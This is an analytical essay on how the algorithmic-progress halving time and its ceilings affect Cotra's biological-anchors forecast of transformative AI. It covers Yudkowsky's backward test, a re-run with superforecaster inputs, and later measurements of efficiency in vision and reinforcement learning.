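This distinction weakens Hernandez and Brown's argument for a faster rate before a capability appears. They based that argument on problems that at first could be solved only by brute-force search. Under Cotra's definition, the discovery that made such a problem feasible was a breakthrough, so it is not a reason to shorten the halving time for an anchor with a finite compute requirement.

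But it is hard to separate incremental progress from breakthroughs. Hernandez and Brown thought the step from DQN to AlphaGo might have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1,000. One forecaster could call this a breakthrough and leave it out of the trend, while another could count it as ten halvings, and they would get very different rates from the same history. If AI advances mainly through jumps of this size, a forecaster who leaves them all out will get a halving time that is too long.

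According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought her model would understate the probability of transformative AI at later dates, because by then researchers would probably have found ways to build it other than scaling up the methods of 2020. She thought it would overstate the probability at early dates, because obstacles such as regulation could delay a model that developers could already afford.

### How much confidence she had in the estimate

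Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of her other three main inputs, and that she hadn't searched the literature systematically. She saw "massive room for judgment in whether and how much to shade upward", and expected many readers to change her figures, some in the opposite direction. Marius Hobbhahn later chose a faster rate in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. His best guess was a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years, close to the ImageNet result with little or no adjustment.

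However, Hadshar quotes her as saying that her forecasts of hardware prices were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", because the chip industry publishes detailed projections that she hadn't read. By comparison, there were only two papers on algorithmic progress, and she had studied one of them.

Her other uncertainties were much larger, which also helps to explain why she gave algorithms so little attention. She told Filan that her estimate of how much compute a transformative model would need spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. The gap between a 16-month and a 30-month halving time is small by comparison, at a factor of about 11 over ten years, or roughly one order of magnitude. Over thirty years, it would grow to a factor of more than 1,000 if progress hit no ceiling.

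Early readers of the draft suggested that Cotra enter algorithmic progress as a range of possible rates. She agreed that a proper model would do so, with a wide range, and listed this among the most important directions for further work. The 2020 version uses one fixed halving time per anchor, so its spread of arrival dates does not include uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve.

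## How the halving time and its ceiling move a timeline distribution

If the halving time is fixed, a short calculation shows how many years a faster or slower rate shifts a forecast. The dates below come from simplified arithmetic with constant rates, not from Cotra's spreadsheet.

### The crossing date

The compute a developer can afford is the budget multiplied by the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. If the price of computation halves every *a* years and spending doubles every *b* years, affordable compute doubles 1/a + 1/b times a year. Meanwhile better algorithms halve the requirement 1/h times a year, where *h* is the halving time in years. Each of these doublings and halvings closes the gap by a factor of two, so a gap of G orders of magnitude closes after

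years = 3.32 × G ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/h)

Hadshar lists 2.5 years as Cotra's value for both *a* and *b*, so hardware and spending together contribute 0.8 doublings a year. The table applies the formula to a gap of ten orders of magnitude.

| Halving time | Years to close the gap | Share of the gap closed by algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | 42 | 0% |
| 3 years | 29 | 29% |
| 2.5 years | 28 | 33% |
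| 2 years | 26 | 38% |
| 16 months | 21 | 48% |
| 8 months | 14 | 65% |

Choosing a halving time of three years instead of two moves the date by less than four years, even for a gap this large. Replacing a halving time of 2.5 years with the ImageNet rate of 16 months brings the date forward by about six years. The effect is modest because cheaper chips and bigger budgets would eventually close the gap even if algorithms never improved.

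For the same reason, the halving time matters more when the other two trends slow down. If spending grew by only 3% a year, the long-run growth rate Cotra assumed for the largest economy, closing the gap would take 39 years with a halving time of 2.5 years and 28 years with one of 16 months, a difference of nearly 12 years.

When *h* is 2.5 years, the wait is about two years shorter if spending doubles every two years, as in Epoch AI's summary of the model, than if it doubles every 2.5 years.

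In a comment under Cotra's September 2020 post, a reader described the requirements distribution as shifting left by about one order of magnitude a decade, which is a halving time of about three years. The reader also pointed out that the framework allows something other than algorithms to lower the barrier. Someone who thinks that training data is the real constraint can start from a higher requirement and replace the algorithmic trend with a trend in data gathering. The formula stays the same, and *h* becomes the time in which that barrier halves.

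### Adding a ceiling

Cotra's ceilings complicate this arithmetic. Her medium-horizon anchor has a 2020 requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which algorithmic progress can reduce by at most three orders of magnitude. At her 2022 figure of 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, her $1 billion training run in 2025 buys 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. With a halving time of two years, five years of progress cut the requirement to about 5.3 × 10^33 FLOP. The remaining gap is just over six orders of magnitude, or 20.4 doublings, and closes at 1.3 doublings a year. Without a ceiling, the compute available for a training run would therefore reach the requirement 15.7 years later, in late 2040.

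By that date, however, algorithms would have cut the requirement about 1,300-fold, and the ceiling allows only a 1,000-fold cut. Algorithmic progress therefore stops shortly before the crossing, and better hardware and higher spending have to close the remaining gap. This delays the crossing by about half a year, to early 2041.

In general, the crossing date with a ceiling is the later of two dates: the date the formula gives without a ceiling, and the date when a developer can afford the compute still required after algorithms have delivered their full saving. For this anchor, that remaining requirement is 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Going from 3.8 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^31 FLOP takes 12.9 doublings. Hardware and spending supply 0.8 doublings a year, so this takes until 2041 however quickly algorithms improve.

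| Halving time | Algorithms reach the ceiling | Crossing with the ceiling | Crossing without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2050 | 2044 | 2044 |
| 2 years | 2040 | 2041 | 2041 |
| 16 months | 2033 | 2041 | 2037 |
| 8 months | 2027 | 2041 | 2032 |

For Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor, any halving time shorter than about 25 months gives the same crossing date at the median, provided the ceiling stays the same. Cotra lengthened the ImageNet halving time from 16 months to two years, which is still just under that limit, so her change does not move the date.

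The ceiling has a large effect. With an eight-month halving time, raising the ceiling from three orders of magnitude to four moves the crossing from 2041 to 2037, and raising it to five moves the crossing to 2033. With a 16-month halving time, one extra order of magnitude recovers almost all the benefit of the faster rate.

This makes it risky to change one number without the other. Someone who enters an eight-month halving time and keeps the ceiling is assuming that researchers will make three orders of magnitude of progress in under seven years and then almost none for the rest of the century. That could happen if researchers are using up a fixed stock of ideas more quickly, but a fast rate is also some evidence that the stock was larger than Cotra thought. On ImageNet, researchers cut the compute needed by 1.6 orders of magnitude in seven years, more than half of the reduction she allowed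 the medium-horizon anchor by 2100.

The exact kink at 25 months comes from treating the ceiling as a hard stop. In Cotra's model, progress slows gradually as it approaches its maximum, so a shorter halving time can still help a little near the ceiling, and the true crossing dates will be somewhat later than these.

The starting price of compute also affects the timeline. In 2020 Cotra assumed about 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Allowing for five years of falling prices, $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, roughly a tenth of the figure above. Cotra revised the price in 2022 for three reasons, which Hadshar lists: a newer chip was two to three times as powerful per dollar, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and developers were using about half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third. The revision moves the medium-horizon crossing from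 2045 to 2041, a larger change than the difference between halving times of two and three years.

### From one anchor to the whole distribution

A single crossing date assumes a single requirement. Across all of Cotra's anchors, the probability that a transformative model is affordable by year *y* is

P(y) = Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ(A(y) × Sᵢ(y))

Here wᵢ is the weight on anchor *i*, A(y) is the affordable compute, and Sᵢ(y) is the total factor by which algorithms have cut that anchor's requirement since 2020. Fᵢ(x) is the probability, if the anchor is right, that x FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods. The halving time and the ceiling affect the forecast only through Sᵢ. Faster progress raises the effective compute at which each Fᵢ is evaluated.

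Cotra meant each weight as the probability that the minimum compute needed is about what that anchor predicts. She set the weights partly by starting with the highest anchor, evolution, and working down. She thought it about 90% likely that the evolution anchor's compute would be enough, and could imagine someone defending 75%, but not 50% or lower. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft. Its training used about 10^23 FLOP, less than the evolution anchor counts for a single second of animal history, but it could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

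She saw an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor, or less compute, would be enough, and called that anchor a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side. She gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expected researchers to find ways to give models feedback after hours or days on skills that might naively take months or years to assess.

Each anchor also covers a wide range of requirements. The horizon length alone can vary by a factor of 1,000 within each category of neural network anchor. For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra used skewed distributions with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, so some of the evolution anchor's probability lies far below its median.

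She then cut off the low end of the distributions, reasoning that if AlphaStar's compute had been enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have done so already. She assigned a probability of about zero to anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions toward the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the others. The cut applies only to 2020 methods, so later requirements can fall below 10^23 FLOP.

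The next table gives each anchor's median crossing date, using the 2022 price and limiting spending to 1% of the largest economy's output. If the American economy produced $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year, spending reaches that limit in about 2047, at roughly $470 billion for a single run. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, which delays the crossing dates of the two most expensive anchors.

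| Anchor | Weight | Cotra's halving time and ceiling | 16 months, same ceiling | 16 months, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2025 | Before 2025 | Before 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 2034 | 2031 | 2030 |
| Genome | 10% | 2041 | 2037 | 2035 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 2041 | 2041 | 2037 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 2055 | 2055 | 2045 |
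| Evolution | 10% | 2070 | 2070 | 2053 |
| None of these | 10% | After 2100 | After 2100 | After 2100 |

While the ceilings stay in place, the faster rate brings forward the dates only for the anchors that require less compute. Developers can afford the short-horizon and genome requirements before algorithmic progress reaches Cotra's ceilings, so a faster rate lets them afford those requirements sooner. It doesn't change the dates for the long-horizon and evolution anchors, because progress has already reached the ceilings by the time developers can afford that much compute.

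Removing the ceilings reverses this pattern. The evolution anchor now moves the most, by 17 years, and the short-horizon anchor moves by only about four years, because a faster rate has more time to compound before a distant crossing than before a near one.

### The model's output and what the rate changes

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gives about an 8% chance that the compute for a transformative model will be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI puts the 10% point at 2031 and the median at 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

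The 46% is lower than the 65% of the weight on anchors with median crossing dates before 2050, partly because an anchor has contributed only half of its probability by its median date. Some of the medium-horizon anchor's range lies well above 3 × 10^34 FLOP and takes much longer to reach. The 2020 output also used the older, less favourable price of computation.

The output can never exceed 90%, because 10% of the weight is on all the anchors being too low. On the 2020 prices, a developer in 2100 could afford very roughly 10^36 FLOP. That is also the evolution anchor's median after the full saving from algorithmic progress, so about half of that anchor's 10% weight is on amounts of compute the developer couldn't afford. Together these account for about 15 of the 22 percentage points by which the output falls short of 100% in 2100. The rest comes from the **high-compute** ends of the other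 anchors, which would also be unaffordable.

If the ceilings are hard stops, that 2100 figure depends on their size and not on the halving times, because at Cotra's rates all six anchors reach their ceilings by 2053. The short- and medium-horizon anchors reach theirs around 2040, and the evolution anchor is the last, in 2053.

The model's output also gives a rough estimate of how much the probability rises with faster progress. Between 2030 and 2050, the cumulative probability rises by 38 percentage points. Over the same period, hardware and spending add about 4.5 orders of magnitude, and algorithms add a little under two on average across the anchors. Each order of magnitude therefore adds about six percentage points, and probably somewhat less around 2030, where the probability density is lower.

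If every anchor had a 16-month halving time and kept its ceiling, algorithmic progress would reduce the compute required by a little under one extra order of magnitude by 2030. The probability for that year would rise from 8% to perhaps 12 or 13%. By 2050 the extra reduction would almost vanish, because five of the six anchors reach their ceilings by then even at Cotra's rates, and the probability would change by less than a point. Without ceilings, the same halving time would reduce the compute required by nearly four extra orders of magnitude by 2050 and raise the probability by roughly 20 points, to about two-thirds.

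A re-run of the actual spreadsheet is consistent with this. Hadshar lengthened the halving time in forecasters' inputs by a factor of 1.7 and found no significant shift in the output.

Some of Cotra's other judgements matter more for the middle of the century. If she had put 25% instead of 10% on the possibility that all the anchors are too low, and scaled the other weights down to match, the probability for 2050 would have fallen from 46% to about 38%. She thought plausible changes to all her inputs together could put the median anywhere from 2040 to 2080.

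Lengthening the halving time from 16 months to two or three years removes about a third of the probability of transformative AI within ten years, but it barely changes the median unless the ceilings are also too low. So whether the 2020 halving time was too slow depends partly on which of these results someone cares about.

### When the halving time is uncertain

All these calculations treat *h* as known. Suppose instead that halving times of one, two and four years are equally likely. Two years is Cotra's figure for the medium-horizon anchor.

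The next table shows the probability that a developer can afford the medium-horizon requirement by a given year, with the three-order ceiling. It uses the 2022 price and assumes that the requirement follows a bell curve over orders of magnitude, centred on 3 × 10^34 FLOP with a standard deviation of three orders. The standard deviation is illustrative and does not come from Cotra.

| Halving time | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
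|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18.5% | 46.2% | 72.8% |
| 2 years | 8.1% | 46.2% | 72.8% |
| 4 years | 5.0% | 27.7% | 64.1% |
| Average of the three | 10.5% | 40.0% | 69.9% |

Averaging over the three rates widens the distribution at both ends. The probability for 2030 rises from 8.1% to 10.5%, an increase of almost a third. The probability that the milestone has still not been reached in 2050 rises from about 27% to 30%, a smaller proportional increase.

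This is partly because the compute saving depends on the number of halvings, which is the number of years divided by the halving time. Over ten years, a two-year halving time saves 1.5 orders of magnitude. Shortening it to one year adds another 1.5, while lengthening it to four years removes only 0.75. Lengthening it further can never remove more than the original 1.5, but shortening it can keep adding to the saving until the ceiling is reached.

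The shape of the requirements distribution adds to this effect. In 2030 the affordable amount of compute is still far into the lower tail, where each further order of magnitude contains more probability than the last. Raising the amount by a given number of orders of magnitude therefore adds more probability than lowering it by the same number removes.

A forecaster with several candidate halving times should run the model separately with each one and average the resulting probabilities, rather than average the halving times. The two ends of the range that Cotra took from Christiano were 13 and 36 months, which average to 24.5 months, just above the fast end of her own range. Averaging the number of halvings per year instead gives a halving time of about 19 months, which is the correct figure for expected progress in orders of magnitude. But that figure still hides the uncertainty, which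 separate runs preserve.

By 2040, though, averaging over the rates lowers the probability in the table from 46% to 40% because of the ceiling. With a one-year halving time, algorithmic progress reaches its limit of three orders of magnitude by 2030, so by 2040 the fast case is no longer ahead of the two-year case, while the slow case is still well behind. Without a ceiling, the fast case would reach 82% by 2040 and the average would be 52%, above the figure for a fixed two-year rate.

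If a model makes the rate uncertain but keeps the ceiling fixed, the ceiling therefore limits the effect of fast progress but not of slow progress. Cotra also had even less evidence for her ceilings than for her halving times, because no measured series shows where progress in machine learning ends. These are good reasons to give the ceiling a distribution whenever *h* has one.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also be correlated with other inputs. Hernandez and Brown thought that rising investment had helped to sustain algorithmic progress. If that is right, algorithmic progress and spending growth will tend to be fast together or slow together. For a gap of ten orders of magnitude with no ceiling, halving times of one and four years give waits of 18 and 32 years if spending doubles every 2.5 years in both cases. If spending instead doubles every two years in the fast case and every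 five in the slow one, the waits become 17 and 39 years. The late tail grows much more than the early one because a long wait depends heavily on the remaining growth in spending.

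## 2021 to 2023: objections, and the model run with other inputs

If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two or three years, older algorithms should be able to do the same task with modestly more compute. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought Cotra's dates were too late, tested her assumption against history this way in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Grace had been a visiting fellow.

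### The backward test

According to Yudkowsky, Cotra's rate implied that a team using only techniques from before the Transformer could have matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice GPT-2's compute. It also implied that a team with 2006 technology could have built a system that played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo. He put the implied gain in efficiency from 2006 to 2021 at about 50-fold.

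AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016, so the Go example covers about ten years. The table gives the extra compute that methods ten years older should need at different halving times.

| Halving time | Extra compute with ten-year-old methods |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 10× |
| 2.5 years | 16× |
| 2 years | 32× |
| 16 months | 180× |
| 8 months | 33,000× |

Yudkowsky found such small multiples absurd. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers, and making a network wider didn't help much. The leading entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings, averaged the outputs of 107 models. Nobody then had a standard way to get much better results from much more compute. Sixteen times the compute would have done little for methods like these, and 180 times might not have done much more.

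The test is therefore a problem for any constant rate, fast or slow. When a method stops improving with scale, no amount of extra compute brings it to the new level of performance, so there is no compute ratio from which to calculate a halving time.

Yudkowsky also made a milder objection, which Cotra could address by assuming a faster rate of algorithmic progress. He argued that even a fairly small change within deep learning, such as a better way to train a large network in pieces, would upset her forecast if it reduced the compute needed by much more than half in two years.

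Yudkowsky's own rough history of AI implies an average rate of progress close to Cotra's. He suggested that in 1960 the most efficient known way to reach general intelligence, given unlimited computation, might have been to rerun evolution, which would take 10^43 operations. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, had since reduced this by ten orders of magnitude. Over about sixty years, that is a halving time of 22 months. Yudkowsky called this "a clever argument" and didn't endorse it as a forecasting method, so the figure is weak evidence. But it suggests that he and Cotra disagreed less about the average speed of progress than about how smooth it is and how far it can go. Her highest ceiling allowed a reduction of five orders of magnitude by 2100, whereas his history already includes a reduction of ten by 2021.

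### The replies and what they concede

Yudkowsky wrote his essay as an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy, and he left its answer to the backward test blank because he couldn't predict it. Cotra's report already contained one possible answer. She had excluded breakthroughs from her rate, so if the rise of deep learning was a breakthrough, the test applies the rate to a kind of progress it doesn't cover. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also interprets the disagreement this way, saying that Cotra's model includes normal scientific progress in algorithms but leaves out paradigm shifts.

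Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who commented under the essay, guessed that Cotra would describe the 2.5-year halving time as an average across tasks, with much faster progress on some of them. He thought incremental progress was probably slower than that, but that occasional breakthroughs made the overall rate faster. In his view, a forecaster could reasonably lengthen the halving time for incremental progress and still expect a transformative model sooner than Cotra did. He added that the timing would be very hard to predict because it depended so much on when the breakthroughs came.

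Cotra replied that she had imagined a team of good researchers, about as large as AlphaGo's, starting a dedicated project in a given year with practically unlimited money. She defined the compute a task requires in that year as the amount the team would buy under the best plan it could carry out in roughly two to five years. A team that started in 2006 could therefore have kept inventing new methods until 2011, whereas Yudkowsky had restricted it to the technology of 2006. She did think such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years early with "significantly more compute", though she wasn't sure how much more.

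This definition makes the requirement harder to measure, because it depends on hypothetical research projects, which can't be rerun the way Hernandez and Brown could rerun old networks. If progress is steady, allowing time for invention lowers the requirement by the same factor every year and leaves the halving time unchanged. If progress comes in jumps, the requirement drops suddenly once a five-year project could produce the next breakthrough. A rate measured before or after the jump won't include that drop.

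Chess illustrates the difference. Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern engine, counting only the compute used during play. He estimated that a team with modern algorithms could have won in 1995 with about 50 times less compute. That is a halving time of about three and a half years over the twenty years he considered, as slow as the slowest rate Cotra used. But when he asked how much compute a 1995 program would need to reach the 2015 standard, he concluded that "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance".

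So progress over the same twenty years looks slow when the target is a level that programs had already reached, and extremely fast when the target is a new one. This is the most useful evidence in the exchange on whether an untried task should get a slower rate, and it counts against Cotra's adjustment. But it comes from only one game, and the computation used in play may not behave like the computation used in training.

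Mark Xu, another commenter, offered an explanation. Adding compute improves each algorithm within a certain range, beyond which the returns fall steeply. Old and new algorithms perform about equally well at small scales, and the new ones pull ahead mainly because they keep improving at scales where the old ones have stalled. Xu counted most of this later improvement as hardware progress because it required more compute. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, pointed out that more compute also helps researchers find better algorithms by letting them run more experiments.

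Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that a single smooth relation between compute and performance would hold across very different algorithms. She also asked what it means to state a requirement in terms of 2020 methods if those methods stall before reaching transformative AI. Kokotajlo answered that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 algorithms, and that Cotra gave this a 50% chance.

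Cotra's question is about the compute requirement itself, and the backward test weakens that part of her forecast most. The replies defend the halving time by applying it only to methods that already work with some finite amount of compute. Cotra put about 90% of her weight on anchors that assume 2020 methods meet this condition. A forecaster in 2006 who was equally confident that the methods of that time could master Go would probably have been wrong.

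### A bound on the date or a best guess

Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the report as a way to bound timelines. He argued that if developers can afford to train a transformative model by brute force in some year, somebody will probably have built one by then, either that way or more cheaply. A new paradigm would bring AI earlier than the calculated date, so that date can still serve as a soft upper limit.

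He also thought Yudkowsky was too confident that a new paradigm would take over by 2040. In the reply that *Biological Anchors* quotes, he pointed out that deep learning had been the main source of AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade. Paradigms may have changed more often before 2012, but he thought this was probably because the field was making less progress.

Yudkowsky had already objected that the bound holds only if the brute-force method works. He suspected that the GPT architecture, enlarged to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Events have since supported Cotra on this point. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective says her report was right about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger training runs would keep producing more capable models. But it also says that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

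A long halving time is a cautious choice for an upper limit on the date, because if algorithms improve faster than expected, the limit is later than necessary but still holds. The same choice makes a median too late. Cotra thought her model could err in either direction and treated its date as a central estimate, so her lengthened halving times are harder to defend in the median she published than they would be in an upper limit.

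### Changing the inputs

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the halving time. He cited Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and joked that adjustable inputs like the halving time explained how Cotra had landed on 2050. But changing the halving time barely moves the median when her ceilings are in place, so it would have been a poor way of reaching a chosen date.

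*Biological Anchors* reports a re-run of her spreadsheet that illustrates this. The reviewer shortened the algorithmic halving time to 1.5 years, close to the ImageNet rate, but also slowed the fall in hardware prices from a halving every 2.5 years to one every 3.5. He cut the spending limit from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%, and changed the weights on the anchors. The median forecast moved from 2052 to about 2065.

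The new rates alone would have brought the date forward. If spending doubles every 2.5 years, the new halving times for prices and algorithms close the gap at 1.35 doublings a year, compared with 1.2 for Cotra's price trend and the middle of her algorithmic range. But spending now reaches its limit in about 2037 instead of 2047. Once algorithms have also reached their limits, almost all further progress has to come from falling hardware prices, which the reviewer had assumed would fall more slowly.

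In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040. The change doesn't seem to have come from a faster halving time, since Hadshar's later comparison pairs her revised price of computation with the old halving time of 2 to 3.5 years. Cotra also thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was a little less likely because of a downturn in technology shares. The revised price moves the medium-horizon crossing by only four years, so much of the ten-year change probably came from her other judgements.

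The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the forecast rested on inputs that had received little study, and Hobbhahn argued that using fixed values for the inputs made the forecast overconfident. Hobbhahn's objection applies to the halving time, as the earlier example with three possible rates showed. A forecasting tournament held in 2022 provides a way to check nostalgebraist's objection.

### The forecasting tournament

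The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Three of its questions were close enough to the inputs of Cotra's model for Hadshar to run the model with the answers. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these questions.

| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
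|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The forecasts in the last row are not directly comparable, because the superforecasters predicted efficiency on ImageNet up to 2030, while Cotra predicted the requirement for a transformative model up to 2100. The superforecasters' figure of 1.6 years, or 19 months, is also longer than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had measured, because the median forecast was based on progress on ImageNet slowing down. Some forecasters suggested there might be a hard limit on how little computation a good image classifier needs. Others pointed to newer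 networks that appeared to use far less computation than EfficientNet, which suggested that large gains had already happened.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a probability of about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100. Her own inputs give 8%, 46% and 78%. The superforecasters' inputs move the median to around 2090, even though they include faster algorithmic progress than hers.

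Part of the reason is the starting point, since their budget and price buy about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, roughly 150 times less than Cotra expected a developer to afford in 2025. Hardware and spending then add only 0.36 doublings a year, compared with 0.8 in her forecast. Hadshar found that spending accounted for more of the difference than any other input.

When Hadshar applied Cotra's adjustment to the superforecasters' halving time, lengthening it from 1.6 to 2.72 years, the output barely changed, because algorithmic progress is subject to ceilings. On the medium-horizon anchor, it reaches its ceiling in 2036 at the faster rate and in 2047 at the slower one. But hardware and spending take until about 2080 to close the rest of the gap, so the crossing date is the same. At the median, the longer halving time delays only the lifetime anchor, which has just 5% of the weight, by about four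 years.

We therefore can't tell from this check whether Cotra was right to lengthen the halving time. With hardware improving and spending growing this slowly, almost any plausible rate of algorithmic progress would have given the same answer.

The slow inputs soon looked wrong. By 2023, according to Epoch AI's estimates, the largest training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, and computation was cheaper than they had predicted. Their median forecasts imply that the largest run would cost only about $300 million in 2050. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence for late timelines. It also did not represent the superforecasters' own view. They gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model gives about 35% with their inputs.

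The results support nostalgebraist's complaint for hardware and spending. Cotra had studied algorithmic progress even less, but it made little difference in this comparison.

The superforecasters also gave a low probability to faster algorithmic progress. Removing the 1.7-fold adjustment from Hadshar's published range gives a 90% interval of about 1.5 to 3.4 years for the ImageNet halving time. In December 2022, shortly after the tournament closed, Epoch AI published an estimate of nine months for image recognition.

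### The rate in two models from 2023

Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* keeps the basic structure of Cotra's forecast. It combines an estimate of the compute required for transformative AI with projections of algorithmic progress, investment, and the supply and cost of computation. The compute estimate comes from Epoch AI's Direct Approach framework. With default values calibrated on historical estimates, the model gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050.

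As with Cotra's model, the forecaster still has to decide what share of the measured halvings carries over. Epoch AI estimated a halving time of nine months for vision. If half of those halvings carry over, for example, the compute required for a transformative model halves every 18 months. It halves every two years, as Cotra assumed, if three-eighths carry over, and every three years if a quarter do. A forecaster who accepted Epoch AI's estimate but kept Cotra's range of two to three years would therefore need a much larger adjustment than Cotra made in 2020.

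Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which builds on Cotra's, replaces the fixed halving time with a rate of algorithmic progress that depends on research effort. AI systems supply more of that effort as they become more capable, so a measured halving time is only a starting value. Lengthening it delays the point at which AI begins to speed up research, but the pace after that depends on how much further progress the extra effort produces.

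## 2021 to 2024: whether newer tasks improve more slowly, measured in vision, games and language

If researchers make slower progress on tasks they have studied less, halving times should be longer on newer tasks. When Cotra wrote her report, the measurements covering long periods came mostly from image recognition and planning problems. Between 2021 and 2024, three studies added video games, simulated robots and language, and re-estimated the rate for images. Researchers had worked on some of these tasks for decades and on others for only a couple of years, so comparing their halving times gives a rough test.

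### Image recognition without a fixed target

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) starts from the problem that Hernandez and Brown's 16-month ImageNet figure depends on the accuracy level chosen as the target. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer designs seem to have saved little. If the target is hard, the old network may never reach it at any scale, and the apparent saving becomes enormous.

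Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the halving time at several levels of accuracy, counting only each network's single best guess. It was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 6.7 at 80%, 5.4 at 84% and 0.7 at 88%, which was close to the best result anyone had achieved without extra training data. Most of this tenfold drop occurs between 84% and 88%. Measuring progress against a fixed target therefore works tolerably well when the target is far below the best current performance, but becomes unreliable as the target approaches it. This is a problem for Cotra's forecast, because a transformative model would have to perform better than anything researchers have achieved.

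To avoid choosing a target, Erdil and Besiroglu, who both worked at Epoch AI, collected published results for more than 100 image classifiers and fitted one formula to all of them. Leaving out random error, it is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × ln(compute)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. D has the same form as C, with the number of training images in place of compute. Because the two terms multiply, a network that is short of either compute or data can't score well. Each year of research raises C by b, and doubling the compute raises it by c × ln 2, so the halving time is c × ln 2 ÷ b years.

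The fitted values were 0.159 for b and 0.154 for c, which give a halving time of about eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data, the average halving time was nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They assumed a constant rate because they had too little data to tell whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

They suggested that Hernandez and Brown got a longer halving time partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. But AlexNet scores about 63% on this stricter measure, and their own estimate of the halving time at 60% accuracy is 7.7 months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Most of the difference must have another source, such as the choice of networks or the method of estimation. The new estimate's interval includes both 16 months and the two years that Cotra used for her most heavily weighted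 anchor, so it didn't rule out her rate even for image recognition.

The formula also separates methods that save compute from methods that save data. Compute-saving methods explained between 4 and 11 times as much of the improvement in accuracy as data-saving methods, and the yearly gain in data efficiency was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers' summary, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), attributes more than 75% of algorithmic progress to saving compute. Cotra's neural network anchors depend heavily on how many examples a model needs, and image recognition offers little evidence on how fast that number falls.

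### Games and simulated robots

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, provides more evidence on how much data models need. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, counted the samples a model needed to reach a fixed score. A sample is one step of experience, such as one frame of a video game. He read the counts off training curves in published papers and fitted a trend to the lowest count achieved up to each date.

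Sample efficiency on Atari video games doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score. For simulated robots, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when they received their exact position and movement, and every 4 to 9 months when they saw only images. The commonly quoted range of 5 to 18 months, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, leaves out the extremes of 4 and 24 months.

These halving times are for samples, not compute. Some methods need fewer samples because they train on each one more often, which takes extra compute. Dorner mentions one case in which the compute used per sample rose 32-fold. With that increase, a method that needed a tenth as many samples would still use more than three times as much compute in total. He thought most increases were far smaller, but he didn't measure them.

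Some of Dorner's estimates also depend heavily on how the data are fitted. The record for one of the harder Atari targets changed only once in about three years. Dorner reports a doubling time of 18 months for that target, but other ways of fitting the same data give values from 1.2 to 43 months.

His detailed results allow another test, because a higher score on the same task is a newer achievement. On all five simulated robots with exact information, efficiency improved faster at the higher of two target scores. For a one-legged hopping robot, the doubling time was 24 months at the lower score and 8 months at the higher. But on Atari, progress was slower for the strongest targets, and for one of the image-based robots, the doubling time rose from under four months at the lowest score to nine months at the highest. Harder targets therefore don't always improve faster, although they did in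 Erdil and Besiroglu's results.

### Language

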